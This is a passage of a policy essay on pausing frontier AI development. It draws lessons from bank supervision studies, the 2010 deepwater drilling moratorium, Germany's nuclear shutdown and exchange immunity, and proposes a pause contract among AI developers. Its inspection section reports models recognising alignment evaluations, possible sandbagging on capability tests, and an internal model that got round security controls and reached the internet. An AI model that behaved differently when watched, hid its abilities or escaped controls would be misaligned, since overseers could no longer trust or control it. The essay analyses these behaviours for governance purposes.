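Failures like these attract more attention than the failures that examiners prevent. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need to compare similar banks that received different amounts of it.

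In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) found such a case among savings and loan associations, American lenders that mostly made home loans. In September 1983, the regional body that supervised those in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas for better air connections, not because of trouble at the lenders. Staff got a few months' notice and were offered little money to relocate, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Two field supervisors remained to watch almost 500 lenders across 550,000 square miles.

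New laws had just allowed these lenders to make riskier loans, such as loans to property developers. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the share of assets in risky property investments at federally chartered lenders in the five states with the share at similar lenders elsewhere, before and after the move:

effect = (change in the five states) − (change elsewhere)

All of these lenders followed the same federal rules throughout, so the comparison separates the effect of supervision from that of regulation. The risky share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the five states, or 3.5 points after adjusting for local economies and the lenders' finances. By the end of 1985 the gap had passed 7 points. For a lender with $100 million of assets, 7 points is $7 million of extra risky investments. The average lender of that size had only about $3.5 million of its own capital to absorb losses, which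 would be gone if half of the extra investments went bad.

The oil industry dominated parts of Texas and Louisiana, but it probably doesn't explain the pattern. The two economists found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, and oil mattered little in either state. Similar commercial banks in the five states had a different supervisor and did not show the pattern. The gap stopped widening in 1986, when other regions sent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive inspections, which led to more than 500 criminal referrals. In the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche add that the loss of oversight made failures more likely and more expensive, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent lenders.

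In that system, examiners checked the accounts but could not ask for corrections. Supervisors read the examiners' reports and could press a lender's directors to change course. The move emptied the supervisors' office, while fewer examiners, who had a different employer, left. This suggests that losing the people who could act caused much of the damage. But the number of examinations also fell by 28 percent, which may explain some of it.

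The experiment shows that some supervision is much better than almost none. It is weaker evidence about whether a large bank that already has dozens of examiners would be safer with a few more.

### More hours at the biggest banks

Hirtle and colleagues studied that second question. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and each district's staff concentrate on its largest banks. A medium-sized bank therefore gets more attention if the other banks in its district are small than if they are large. The five largest banks in a district receive 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside their own district's top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog.

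The researchers matched each top-ranked bank with similar banks in other districts that ranked lower. Loans in serious arrears made up a 15 to 25 percent smaller share of the top-ranked banks' loans, and their earnings were steadier. On these figures, 20 percent more supervisory hours went with a 9 to 10 percent fall in the volatility of earnings, which made a bank about as much safer as adding capital worth 1.5 to 2 percent of its assets. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

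Matching is weaker evidence than the Little Rock move, because a bank that dominates its district may differ in ways the data do not capture. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully rule out the effects of weaker competition. All five economists who wrote the two studies worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in the answer. Still, the studies used different methods and periods, and both found that closer supervision reduces financial risk.

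Neither measured misconduct. Wells Fargo was the largest bank in its district, so it should have been among the banks that benefited from extra attention, but its false accounts would hardly have shown up in loan arrears or volatile earnings.

### Supervision after 2025

Barr concluded in 2023 that supervision had to become stronger, but American regulators have moved the other way since 2025. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to reserve formal criticism for violations of law and for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve gave its own supervisors similar instructions that autumn, and planned to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

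The argument for the change is reasonable, and the OCC's review of Wells Fargo supports part of it. The reviewers complained that examiners had paid too much attention to the bank's processes and too little to the information those processes produced. Examiners with less paperwork to check might have more time to ask why 700 people had complained. The staff cut is also much smaller than the loss in 1983, and it affects headquarters, whereas most of the Federal Reserve's examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks.

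But the new standard would make it harder for examiners to issue some early warnings. In March 2010, Wells Fargo's poor system for handling complaints was not obviously illegal, and it posed no visible threat to the finances of such a large bank. Under the proposal, examiners might have had to wait for better evidence before demanding that the bank fix it.

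## Lawsuits against those who order a pause

The online commentator who responded to Alaga and Schuett's paper predicts that companies will go to court over any pause that somebody else imposes on them. They would dispute the reasons for starting the pause and the conditions for ending it, and they might sue whoever ordered it for lost profits. If so, a judge may block a pause before it has achieved anything, or the fear of paying damages may stop anyone from ordering one.

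After an oil spill in 2010 and a nuclear accident in 2011, two governments halted rigs and reactors that were not involved in either disaster. Companies sued over both orders and mostly won the legal arguments, but gained very little.

### An oil spill and a 500-foot line

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded off Louisiana on 20 April 2010, oil poured from BP's well for almost three months. President Obama asked the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, to report within 30 days on how to make offshore drilling safer. Salazar delivered the report on 27 May and the next day ordered a six-month moratorium on new deepwater wells. The moratorium stopped work on 33 wells that companies were already drilling, and his department would not consider applications to drill others.

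Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for nearly all the companies drilling the 33 wells, was the first to sue. It went to federal court on 7 June, and about 40 other companies joined the suit. Oil companies may have been reluctant to fight the Interior Department because they need leases and permits from it. Their suppliers had less to fear and were already losing contracts.

On 22 June, 15 days after Hornbeck sued, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency has not explained how the facts led to it, but not just because he would have decided differently. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010), Feldman found several gaps in the agency's explanation.

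The moratorium applied in water deeper than 500 feet, but the report never mentioned that depth and instead discussed the greater risks of drilling below 1,000 feet. It did not analyse the danger at the 33 wells, although most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered a milder alternative, such as stopping each rig until it met the new safety rules.

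The report's most embarrassing fault was its statement that seven engineers had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of them and three other experts the department had consulted said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket moratorium. The draft they had reviewed proposed a pause only for exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.

Feldman called the moratorium "blanket, generic, indeed punitive" and asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" The comparison is weaker than he thought, because regulators sometimes ground every aircraft of one type after a crash until they know the cause. *Stay denied in appeal of offshore moratorium decision* (2010), a post on the blog Legal Planet, similarly objected that it was hardly irrational to halt new drilling until investigators understood the disaster. It added that 500 feet was apparently the depth that separates fixed rigs from floating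 ones.

The department had some evidence of a shared weakness. When a well blows out, steel blades called shear rams are supposed to cut through the drill pipe and help seal the well. In one study the rams failed on three of the six rigs tested, and in another they failed to cut about 16 of 214 pipe samples at the test pressure. A regulator could reasonably have stopped rigs that relied on such equipment until somebody had checked it. But Salazar's order did not make that argument, and Feldman could not make it for him. Feldman's opinion is more convincing about the department's reasoning than about the danger.

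### The drilling that did not resume

Apparently no deepwater drilling resumed during the 20 days the injunction was in force. Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order, and he repeated this to a Senate subcommittee the next day. Officials told industry representatives the same thing six days after the ruling. One person present took it as a signal not to spend money on restarting, according to *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), a later opinion of the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana.

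The best evidence that the rigs stayed idle comes from the government's appeal. The department asked to enforce the moratorium during the appeal. On 8 July the Fifth Circuit (2010) refused because Salazar had not shown that any drilling was likely to resume in the meantime. If a rig had started up, the department would have had a strong reason to tell the judges.

On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first order and issued a second with the same scope, a fuller explanation and thousands more pages of supporting documents. Feldman was sceptical, noting that nearly everything in the new explanation had been available to the department before the first order. But Feldman did not rule on whether the second order was lawful, because Hornbeck's suit concerned the first. Salazar lifted the second order on 12 October, a few weeks before it was due to expire.

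No appeals court ever decided whether the first moratorium was lawful. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal on 29 September 2010 because that moratorium no longer existed. Judge James Dennis dissented, arguing that the second moratorium was almost identical to the first and that his colleagues were avoiding their responsibility.

Feldman later held the department in contempt of court for its determination to get round his injunction, and ordered it to pay about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt ruling by two votes to one in April 2013. Feldman had faulted the department's explanation for the first moratorium, but his injunction did not prohibit a new one, even an identical one. The majority conceded that Hornbeck's victory was "fleeting". Judge Jennifer Elrod, dissenting, worried that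 the decision would encourage others to find creative ways round court orders.

Her worry is reasonable, since Feldman repeatedly ruled against the government and it still got nearly all of its pause. But the result depended on why it had lost. Hornbeck had also argued that a six-month stop to all drilling exceeded the department's powers, and Feldman never ruled on that argument. If he had agreed with Hornbeck, Salazar could not have fixed the problem by writing a better explanation.

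### Germany's three-month shutdown

A tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, and three reactor cores melted. Within five days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government and several state premiers agreed to take Germany's seven oldest reactors offline for three months.

In Germany the states issue such orders, so the federal environment ministry asked them to act and gave them the justification that the reactors' age and the events in Japan were grounds to suspect a danger. Baden-Württemberg sent its order to the utility EnBW the same day, in a letter that largely copied the federal one (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*). On 18 March, Hesse ordered the utility RWE to shut its two reactors at Biblis.

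RWE sued in April 2011, and Hesse's highest administrative court ruled in its favour in February 2013. Wieland (2014) explains in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende* that the court found a procedural error, because the state ministry had not given RWE a hearing. It also found errors of substance, because the legal conditions for a shutdown were not met and the ministry had not used its discretion properly. The ruling became final when the Federal Administrative Court rejected the state's appeals, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. RWE had put its losses from the closure at more than €1 billion in 2011 alone. Parliament had closed Biblis for good by the time RWE won.

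Three other utilities owned reactors that had to close, and none of them challenged the orders at the time. One of them, EnBW, sued for €261 million in damages in 2014. A court in Bonn dismissed the claim in April 2016, although it thought the order had been unlawful. In its view, the state had adopted a decision that others had made, and a general reassessment of risk after Fukushima, together with the reactors' age, did not show that these particular plants might cause harm.

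EnBW lost because German law does not let a company accept an unlawful order and claim compensation from the state afterwards. EnBW should have sued immediately, which would have suspended the order and prevented the loss. Its concern for its customers and its public image did not excuse the delay. E.ON, which claimed about €382 million, lost in Hannover for the same reason, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rejects EOn's compensation claim*.

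EnBW was an unusual plaintiff because the state of Baden-Württemberg and local authorities controlled it. A win would have moved money from the state to a company it partly owned. E.ON also waited to sue, but did not have this excuse.

So the prediction that companies will challenge any enforced pause was right about only one of the four German utilities. More companies may sue next time, because the Bonn and Hannover rulings show that they must do so at once or lose their claim to compensation. Early lawsuits have some benefit for a regulator, since they can reveal a mistake while it can still be corrected.

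But an immediate lawsuit might not have restarted EnBW's reactors. RWE sued promptly, and its Biblis plant stayed shut. As in the Gulf of Mexico, a company that expected the government to get its way in the end had little reason to pay for a restart.

### A permanent closure by act of parliament

Parliament replaced the temporary orders with a law that took effect on 6 August 2011. It set a closing date for every German reactor, with the last due to close in 2022. The utilities challenged this law too, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016).

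The law was treated more leniently than the three-month shutdown, although it did far more damage to the utilities. The state ministries had needed evidence of danger at particular plants, but Parliament did not need any. The Constitutional Court accepted that legislators could react to Fukushima even though it had revealed no new danger in German reactors. Because the technology was so hazardous, they could also give weight to a change in the risks the public would accept. The court did not consider the closures expropriation, since the state had not acquired anything from the utilities.

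But parliament had to treat the owners fairly. A 2002 law had capped the amount of electricity each reactor could still produce, but set no closing date. In late 2010 parliament raised the caps enough to keep the reactors running for another 12 years on average, and the 2011 law cancelled this increase. The court allowed this without compensation because the extension was a political decision only a few months old and the utilities had done nothing to earn it.

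The court objected to two other effects of the law. The new closing dates left two companies unable to use up their original allowances, which had been compensation for the 2002 phase-out. Some companies had also invested in their reactors between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011 because parliament had just extended the reactors' lives. The court gave parliament until June 2018 to fix both problems.

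Parliament's first attempt failed. Its 2018 law was to take effect once the European Commission had approved it or bindingly confirmed that no approval was necessary, but Commission officials sent only an informal letter. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) therefore held that the law had never come into force. The law would have been inadequate anyway, because it made companies try to sell their unused allowances to rivals before claiming compensation, without telling the companies what terms they had to accept.

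The government and the utilities settled in 2021 for €2.428 billion, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase out legal disputes for 2.9b* reports that Vattenfall, a Swedish company, received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. In return, the utilities dropped all their cases over the phase-out.

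This money compensated the companies for electricity they could no longer produce and for wasted investments. None of it was for the three-month shutdown. The original allowances were set in electricity rather than time, so a reactor idle for three months could have produced the same amount later. The fixed closing dates turned a delay into a permanent loss. A law that only paused an activity and let companies use their permits afterwards would probably cost taxpayers much less.

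### Exchanges that can halt trading without paying for it

Some private bodies can also stop other companies' business. Most American stock exchanges are for-profit companies, but they can suspend trading in a share or cancel trades they consider mistaken. Such a decision may cost a trader a lot of money within hours.

The trading firm DL Capital sued Nasdaq for fraud over how it had announced that it was cancelling some trades. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled against the firm in *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq Stock Market, Inc.* (2005). It held that exchanges have absolute immunity from damages when they use regulatory powers that the government has delegated to them, even when they are accused of fraud. The court reasoned that if fraud were an exception, every disappointed trader would find a way to allege it.

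Courts first gave this protection to exchanges' disciplinary hearings, where an exchange acts rather like a judge. They later extended it to other work that a government agency might otherwise do, as Nafday explains in the *University of Chicago Law Review*.

The protection does not cover everything an exchange does. In *Weissman v. National Assn of Securities Dealers Inc*, the full Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to give Nasdaq immunity for promoting shares in WorldCom, a telecoms company that later collapsed in an accounting scandal. The court held that an exchange is immune only when it performs a governmental function, and that its motives do not matter. The Second Circuit's *City of Providence v. BATS Global Markets, Inc* (2017) likewise denied immunity for services that exchanges sell to high-speed trading firms. Suspending trading, however, is one of the clearest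 examples of a protected act.

Immunity is hard on anyone an exchange has wrongly stopped. *Immunocompromised* (2014), an article in a New York University law journal, proposes withdrawing immunity when an exchange acted mainly for business reasons. That would be fairer to traders, but exchanges would have to defend their motives in court after many unpopular decisions.

### What an AI auditor would lack

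An AI auditor that ordered a pause would do much the same job as an exchange that halts trading, but without the same protection from lawsuits. Exchanges get their regulatory powers from a federal statute. The SEC registers them, approves most of their rules and can punish them for breaking those rules, so an exchange remains accountable to the SEC even when a trader cannot sue it. An auditor that relies on a contract with an AI company has no delegated public power, and an American court would have little reason to grant it immunity.

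Suppose an AI company earns $20 million a day in profit from a model, and an auditor orders it to withdraw the model for 30 days. The company loses $600 million in profit. If it has even a 2 percent chance of recovering all of that from the auditor in court, the order costs the auditor $12 million on average, before legal fees. Letting the model pass costs the auditor nothing unless something goes wrong. A small nonprofit auditor might therefore hesitate to order a pause even if it were confident of its findings.

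The auditor can reduce this risk by requiring its clients to waive any claim over an order given in good faith. Courts usually enforce such waivers between well-advised companies, but generally not against a claim of fraud. A client could therefore allege fraud and force the auditor to defend itself, a burden that exchanges avoid under the DL Capital ruling.

A waiver does not bind outsiders either. Cloud providers and business customers could lose money in a pause, as Hornbeck did. American courts rarely make a careless party pay for purely financial losses to people it had no contract with, so these suits would be difficult to win, though they could still be expensive to defend.

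The worry about lawsuits is therefore justified for a purely private auditor, but legislators could remove it. They could license auditors and give them immunity, as they did in effect for exchanges. Or they could let the auditor report its findings and leave it to a government agency to order a pause. The agency would then face most of the lawsuits.

### What an order needs to stand up in court

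A clear statutory power matters most, because it is the one thing an agency cannot supply after it has lost in court. The rules on clinical holds, for instance, list the grounds on which the FDA can stop a drug trial. A company can dispute whether one of those grounds applies, but it would struggle to argue that the FDA cannot stop trials at all. Germany's state ministries had the power to close reactors only under certain conditions, and they had not shown that those conditions existed.

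An order's justification is easier to repair. Salazar needed 45 days to replace his first order with a better-documented one, and he could have avoided this if the first had explained the 500-foot line and described the experts' views honestly. A regulator that has to act immediately could order a pause of two or three weeks on the evidence it has, and use that time to justify a longer one.

Both governments also used a rough proxy for danger to decide what to pause. Salazar used water depth, and Germany used reactor age. Either may be a sensible first guess, but neither identifies which rig or reactor is likely to fail. The narrower pause in the experts' draft would have been easier to defend, as would an order that let each rig resume drilling once its equipment had passed a test.

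A hearing can be brief, and the Hesse ministry could have asked RWE for its comments before signing the order. That would have removed the simplest ground for striking the order down, although the order would still have lacked evidence. The ministry might also have learned that its reasons were weak.

Courts ruled against both governments' orders even though the orders had end dates, but the end dates did limit what the German states might owe. The Bonn court rejected EnBW's claim for losses after 16 June 2011 partly because the three months were over by then. A short pause is also likely to end before a court rules on it. RWE waited 23 months for a ruling on a three-month order. A company that wants to keep working therefore needs an emergency injunction in the first few weeks, when the judge will have little to consider except the regulator's original written reasons.

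## Which of these arrangements would work for AI companies

Engine makers, reactor owners and banks held back because somebody could check on them and make a breach expensive. For the same methods to work on frontier AI developers, five things have to be true:

1. A pause needs only a few companies to take part.
2. An outsider can find out whether one of them is cheating.
3. The penalty for cheating can exceed the gain.
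4. Somebody can stop, or at least slow, the companies that have not signed.
5. The companies can agree in advance on what starts the pause and what ends it.

### Few companies, if the pause is short

A pause has to include every company that could overtake the leaders before it ends, so a longer pause needs more members. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A three-month pause would therefore have to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and probably Meta and xAI too. That is a manageable number compared with the 200 clothing brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord.

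Chinese developers are further behind. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at four to eight months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei thinks it is rarely more than six to twelve. But Chinese companies make much of their progress by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and by using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, they would have less to copy, so the forecasters estimate that they would need about a year to catch up. On those figures, American companies could pause for three months even if China did not, but not for a year.

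A company could also keep to a pause itself and let somebody else do the forbidden work. This problem has already come up with SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. The bill would limit research by developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they point out in *Analyzing SB 27* that a startup could do research with a large developer's models and pass the results back. A pause contract would have to prohibit its members from buying such results.

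### Finding out who is cheating

Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to hide from an inspector who can read a company's computing records. The inspector would find it much harder to tell what the company is doing with a model it has already trained. Developers use their newest models for their own research before customers get access to them.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. An inspector who arrived on the first day of a 90-day pause and also needed 11 weeks would not have an answer until about day 77, so inspectors have to be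 inside the companies before a pause begins.

Inspectors can't rely on test results alone, because models increasingly recognise tests. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. A company could also train a model to do badly on tests where a high score would trigger a pause. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to catch this by giving the model extra training on research tasks, which should bring out any ability it is hiding, and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs of such training. These methods may well reveal what a model can do, but they are less useful for finding out how it behaves when it thinks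 it is unobserved.

Inspectors can be compromised too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervision works only because the government requires it, and compares evaluators without that backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the developer's employees they work beside is likely to apply for a job there eventually. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from developers, although they give it access and free use of their models. Its staff could still be tempted by a job offer. A two-year ban on joining any developer would help, but it would make evaluators harder to recruit. Karpf may also expect too much of government backing, since the examiners at Wells Fargo had legal powers and barely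 used them.

Nuclear inspection is the other popular model. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, rejected it in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). There is good reason to share their doubts, because inspectors can weigh uranium and a reactor can't be sent electronically, whereas a trained model is a file that an employee or a hacker can copy. The comparison works better for chips, which are expensive, scarce and mostly in large buildings. Inspectors should therefore track computing power first and models second.

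Employees may be the best source of information, as they were at the Peach Bottom reactors. Many AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a company that planned to cheat would have to hide it from staff who want the option of slowing down. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient to verify how companies use their computers.

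### Making the penalty exceed the gain

One case suggests that investors will tolerate a delay of a few weeks better than executives might fear. When Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, the company's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the shares had fallen below their original price the week before.

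Many people would lose money if a much longer delay lowered expectations about AI, because roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to those expectations, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

A statute can set penalties that no board would agree to in a contract. SB 27 provides for fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. If legislators chose 1 percent, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $500 million a day, or $45 billion over 90 days. But only California's attorney general could bring a case, and independent checks on companies' computing reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limits begin. Until then, the chance of detection, p, might be too low for even a very large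 penalty, F, to deter violations.

### Reaching companies that stay out

Congress could bind every American developer. Without a statute, the best hope is the method regulators used on hedge funds, which is to work through suppliers that firms outside the agreement need. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's computers within hours, but a chipmaker can only refuse to sell more, because the chips it has already delivered will keep working. Neither has much hold over Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so Google would have to join willingly or be bound by law.

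Talks with China have produced little that would help. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Washington could use a hotline to tell Beijing that American companies had paused and why, but this would not oblige any Chinese company to pause.

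The AI Futures Project replies that a pause at home is worthwhile even if China ignores it. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined government's hackers, so racing ahead may give China a better model to steal. If they spent the pause on security, they might end up with a larger effective lead. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which supports part of this argument. But while security work makes future theft harder, it would not stop companies outside the pause from using open-weight models for research, since anyone can download these models and their developers cannot recall them.

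### What starts a pause, and what ends it

Companies have so far chosen their own triggers and can change them. Anthropic lists three new versions, between 29 April and 8 July 2026, of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that sets its safety thresholds. Companies have good reasons to revise such policies as their models change, but rivals cannot rely on a trigger that one company can rewrite by itself. This autumn Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Some weeks later Amodei presented the delay to its next model as a proactive choice.

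Incidents have been more effective triggers. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Both incidents led OpenAI to pause or delay training, but nothing required its competitors to do the same.

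An agreement to pause after an incident needs a severity threshold. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and if each one started a pause, the companies would hardly ever work. They would also have a reason to conceal incidents, so the contract would need a reporting duty like the one for drug trials.

The end of a pause is harder to define. After Three Mile Island, the owners of similar reactors had a short list of repairs to make, but no such list exists for a model that ignores its instructions, and a company might satisfy a test without fixing the cause of the behavior. A fixed end date is easier to agree on, but companies might prepare for it. The AI Futures Project warns that they could generate training data before a pause and use it afterwards, and that researchers would keep finding ways to run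 models more efficiently. Progress might then jump when the pause ended. Letting companies return to full-scale research in stages would make the jump smaller.

### What should the agreement limit?

"Slow down" is too vague for an inspector to check. The proposals of 2026 would limit four different things.

| What to limit | Example | What an inspector checks | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | 5% of the company's total (AI Futures Project) | Computing records | Disguise research as work for customers |
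| AI's part in AI research | No models less than nine months old (AI Futures Project) | What staff ask models to do | Use a small new model that the rule exempts |
| Releases | No new models until safeguards improve (Anthropic) | What the company sells | Use the model internally |
| Assessed risk | 1% a month (AI Futures Project) | The company's whole operation | Persuade the assessors |

The computing limit would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making its models more capable. If the share for customers were 100 percent, training would stop. Regulators cannot easily tell safety research from other research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish almost everything they did with the safety share. If a company used that share to improve its models, its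 rivals could read what it discovered. The group assumes that safety research would still help improve the models somewhat, by about as much as another 5 percent of computing power would. A company that now devotes half its computing power to research would have to reduce that share to an effective 10 percent.

A rule that AI models must reach a minimum age before they do research would slow progress most when progress was fastest. If new generations arrive every six months, a nine-month minimum means that the models doing research are one or two generations behind the newest. If they arrive every six weeks, the gap is six or seven generations. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should therefore find the rule easy to accept.

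Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, The Straits Times reports, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. During that time it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days inadequate almost beyond words. If dangerous capabilities are six generations away once AI starts to improve itself, as Häggström supposes, waiting 14 days each time would add at most 12 weeks in total, whereas waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The criticism is fair if 14 days is final, but Anthropic has said it may lengthen the wait, and a company that waits alone bears the whole burden.

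SB 27 includes both a computing limit and a waiting period, with the numbers still to be decided. It exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. Lifland and colleagues think this exemption could defeat the waiting period, because training methods are improving so quickly that a small new model may be better than a large one several months old.

Limits on releases are the easiest to check, since anyone can see what a company sells. They are a sensible guard against misuse by customers, which is why Anthropic has held back the general release of new models until its filters improve. But they don't stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

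The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work led to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a maximum. The group's example is 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40 percent in about 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

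The group admits this limit is enormously high and notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. It chose the number because it thinks racing at full speed could carry a 75 percent risk and that the United States could not slow down much and still stay ahead of China. A risk limit would reward a company for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. But no arbitrator could determine whether a company had run a risk of 0.8 or 1.2 percent, and a government could use such a vague standard to punish a company it disliked.

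Two other proposals depend on measuring capability. Amodei would block the training or use of more capable models unless safety had improved to match. Lotz reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and would let those limits change over time. Neither proposal is precise enough for a contract until the companies agree on how to measure capability. Computing power is the best thing to limit first, with a minimum age for research models as a second safeguard.

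### A pause contract for three developers

If three leading American developers wanted a contract that could start within months, they would sign it as an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, because an ordinary contract between them might be illegal and therefore unenforceable.

| Term | What the contract provides |
|---|---|
| Limit | For 90 days, no frontier training, and no capability research with models less than nine months old |
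| Trigger | A model at any of the three breaks into an outside system, and the inspector confirms it within three days |
| Inspector | One nonprofit, with a team already inside each company and the right to publish any breach |
| Deposit | Each company puts money in escrow before the pause and forfeits it to the other two if it cheats |
| Arbitrator | Three people named in advance, who can order a company to stop within two days and must rule within 14 |
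| Outside enforcer | Cloud providers that cut off a company in breach, and a federal court that can hold it in contempt |
| End | Day 90, or earlier if a company outside the agreement takes the lead |

All three companies would continue serving customers and doing safety research during the pause. The inspector would keep their deposits for six months afterward while it checked the records. Otherwise a company could cheat in the last week and get its deposit back before the inspector found out.

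The deposit is the penalty F in the incentive condition, p × (F + L) > G, so it must be larger than G / p − L. Its size depends on these assumptions:

- Each company earns $50 billion a year. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Splitting that evenly, and giving the third company the same, is a simplification.
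- By cheating, a company gains a lead that raises its revenue by 25 percent for one year. G is then $12.5 billion, which is too high if the extra sales cost anything to supply.
- The inspector has a 60 percent chance of noticing, and there is a separate 50 percent chance that an employee reports it. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, so p is 0.8.
- A company caught cheating loses $2 billion of future cooperation, L.

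The deposit must then exceed 12.5 / 0.8 − 2, or about $13.6 billion. That is roughly a quarter of a year's revenue, but an honest company gets it back. If the company could have earned 10 percent a year on the money but earns 4 percent in escrow, it loses about $200 million over the 90 days and about $400 million more over the six months of checking.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The last column assumes a gain of 5 percent of OpenAI's reported $1.4 trillion valuation.

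| Chance of detection | Deposit if cheating gains $12.5 billion | Deposit if cheating gains $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $23.0 billion | $138.0 billion |
| 80% | $13.6 billion | $85.5 billion |
| 95% | $11.2 billion | $71.7 billion |

American courts would be less of an obstacle than they are for clothing brands, because the other signers' losses could justify a large deposit. If a company that cheats takes its extra customers from the other two signers, they lose about as much as it gains, so they could defend a deposit of $12.5 billion in court. That deposit would deter cheating if p × (12.5 + 2) is more than 12.5, where p is the detection rate, so p must be above 86 percent. Better inspection would therefore deter cheating and also make the contract easier to enforce, because a smaller deposit would be enough.

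For the larger gains, a company could stake its own shares instead of cash. Let g be the proportion by which cheating would raise the company's value, and s the part of the company that its owners forfeit if it is caught. Leaving L aside, cheating does not pay if

s > g / (p × (1 + g))

With a detection rate of 80 percent, a company that expects cheating to raise its value by 5 percent must stake about 6 percent of itself to deter cheating, and one that expects a 50 percent gain must stake 42 percent. If cheating would make a company more than five times as valuable, staking the whole company would not be enough.

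### Where the contract would fail

The contract's main weakness is that a company that expects a decisive lead will risk any deposit, and only someone who can shut down its computers can stop it. If one of the three companies is Google, no cloud provider can do that. A court could still hold Google's executives in contempt, but by then the training run might be over. The AI Futures Project is also wary of agreements between companies, because one defection could send all of them back to racing.

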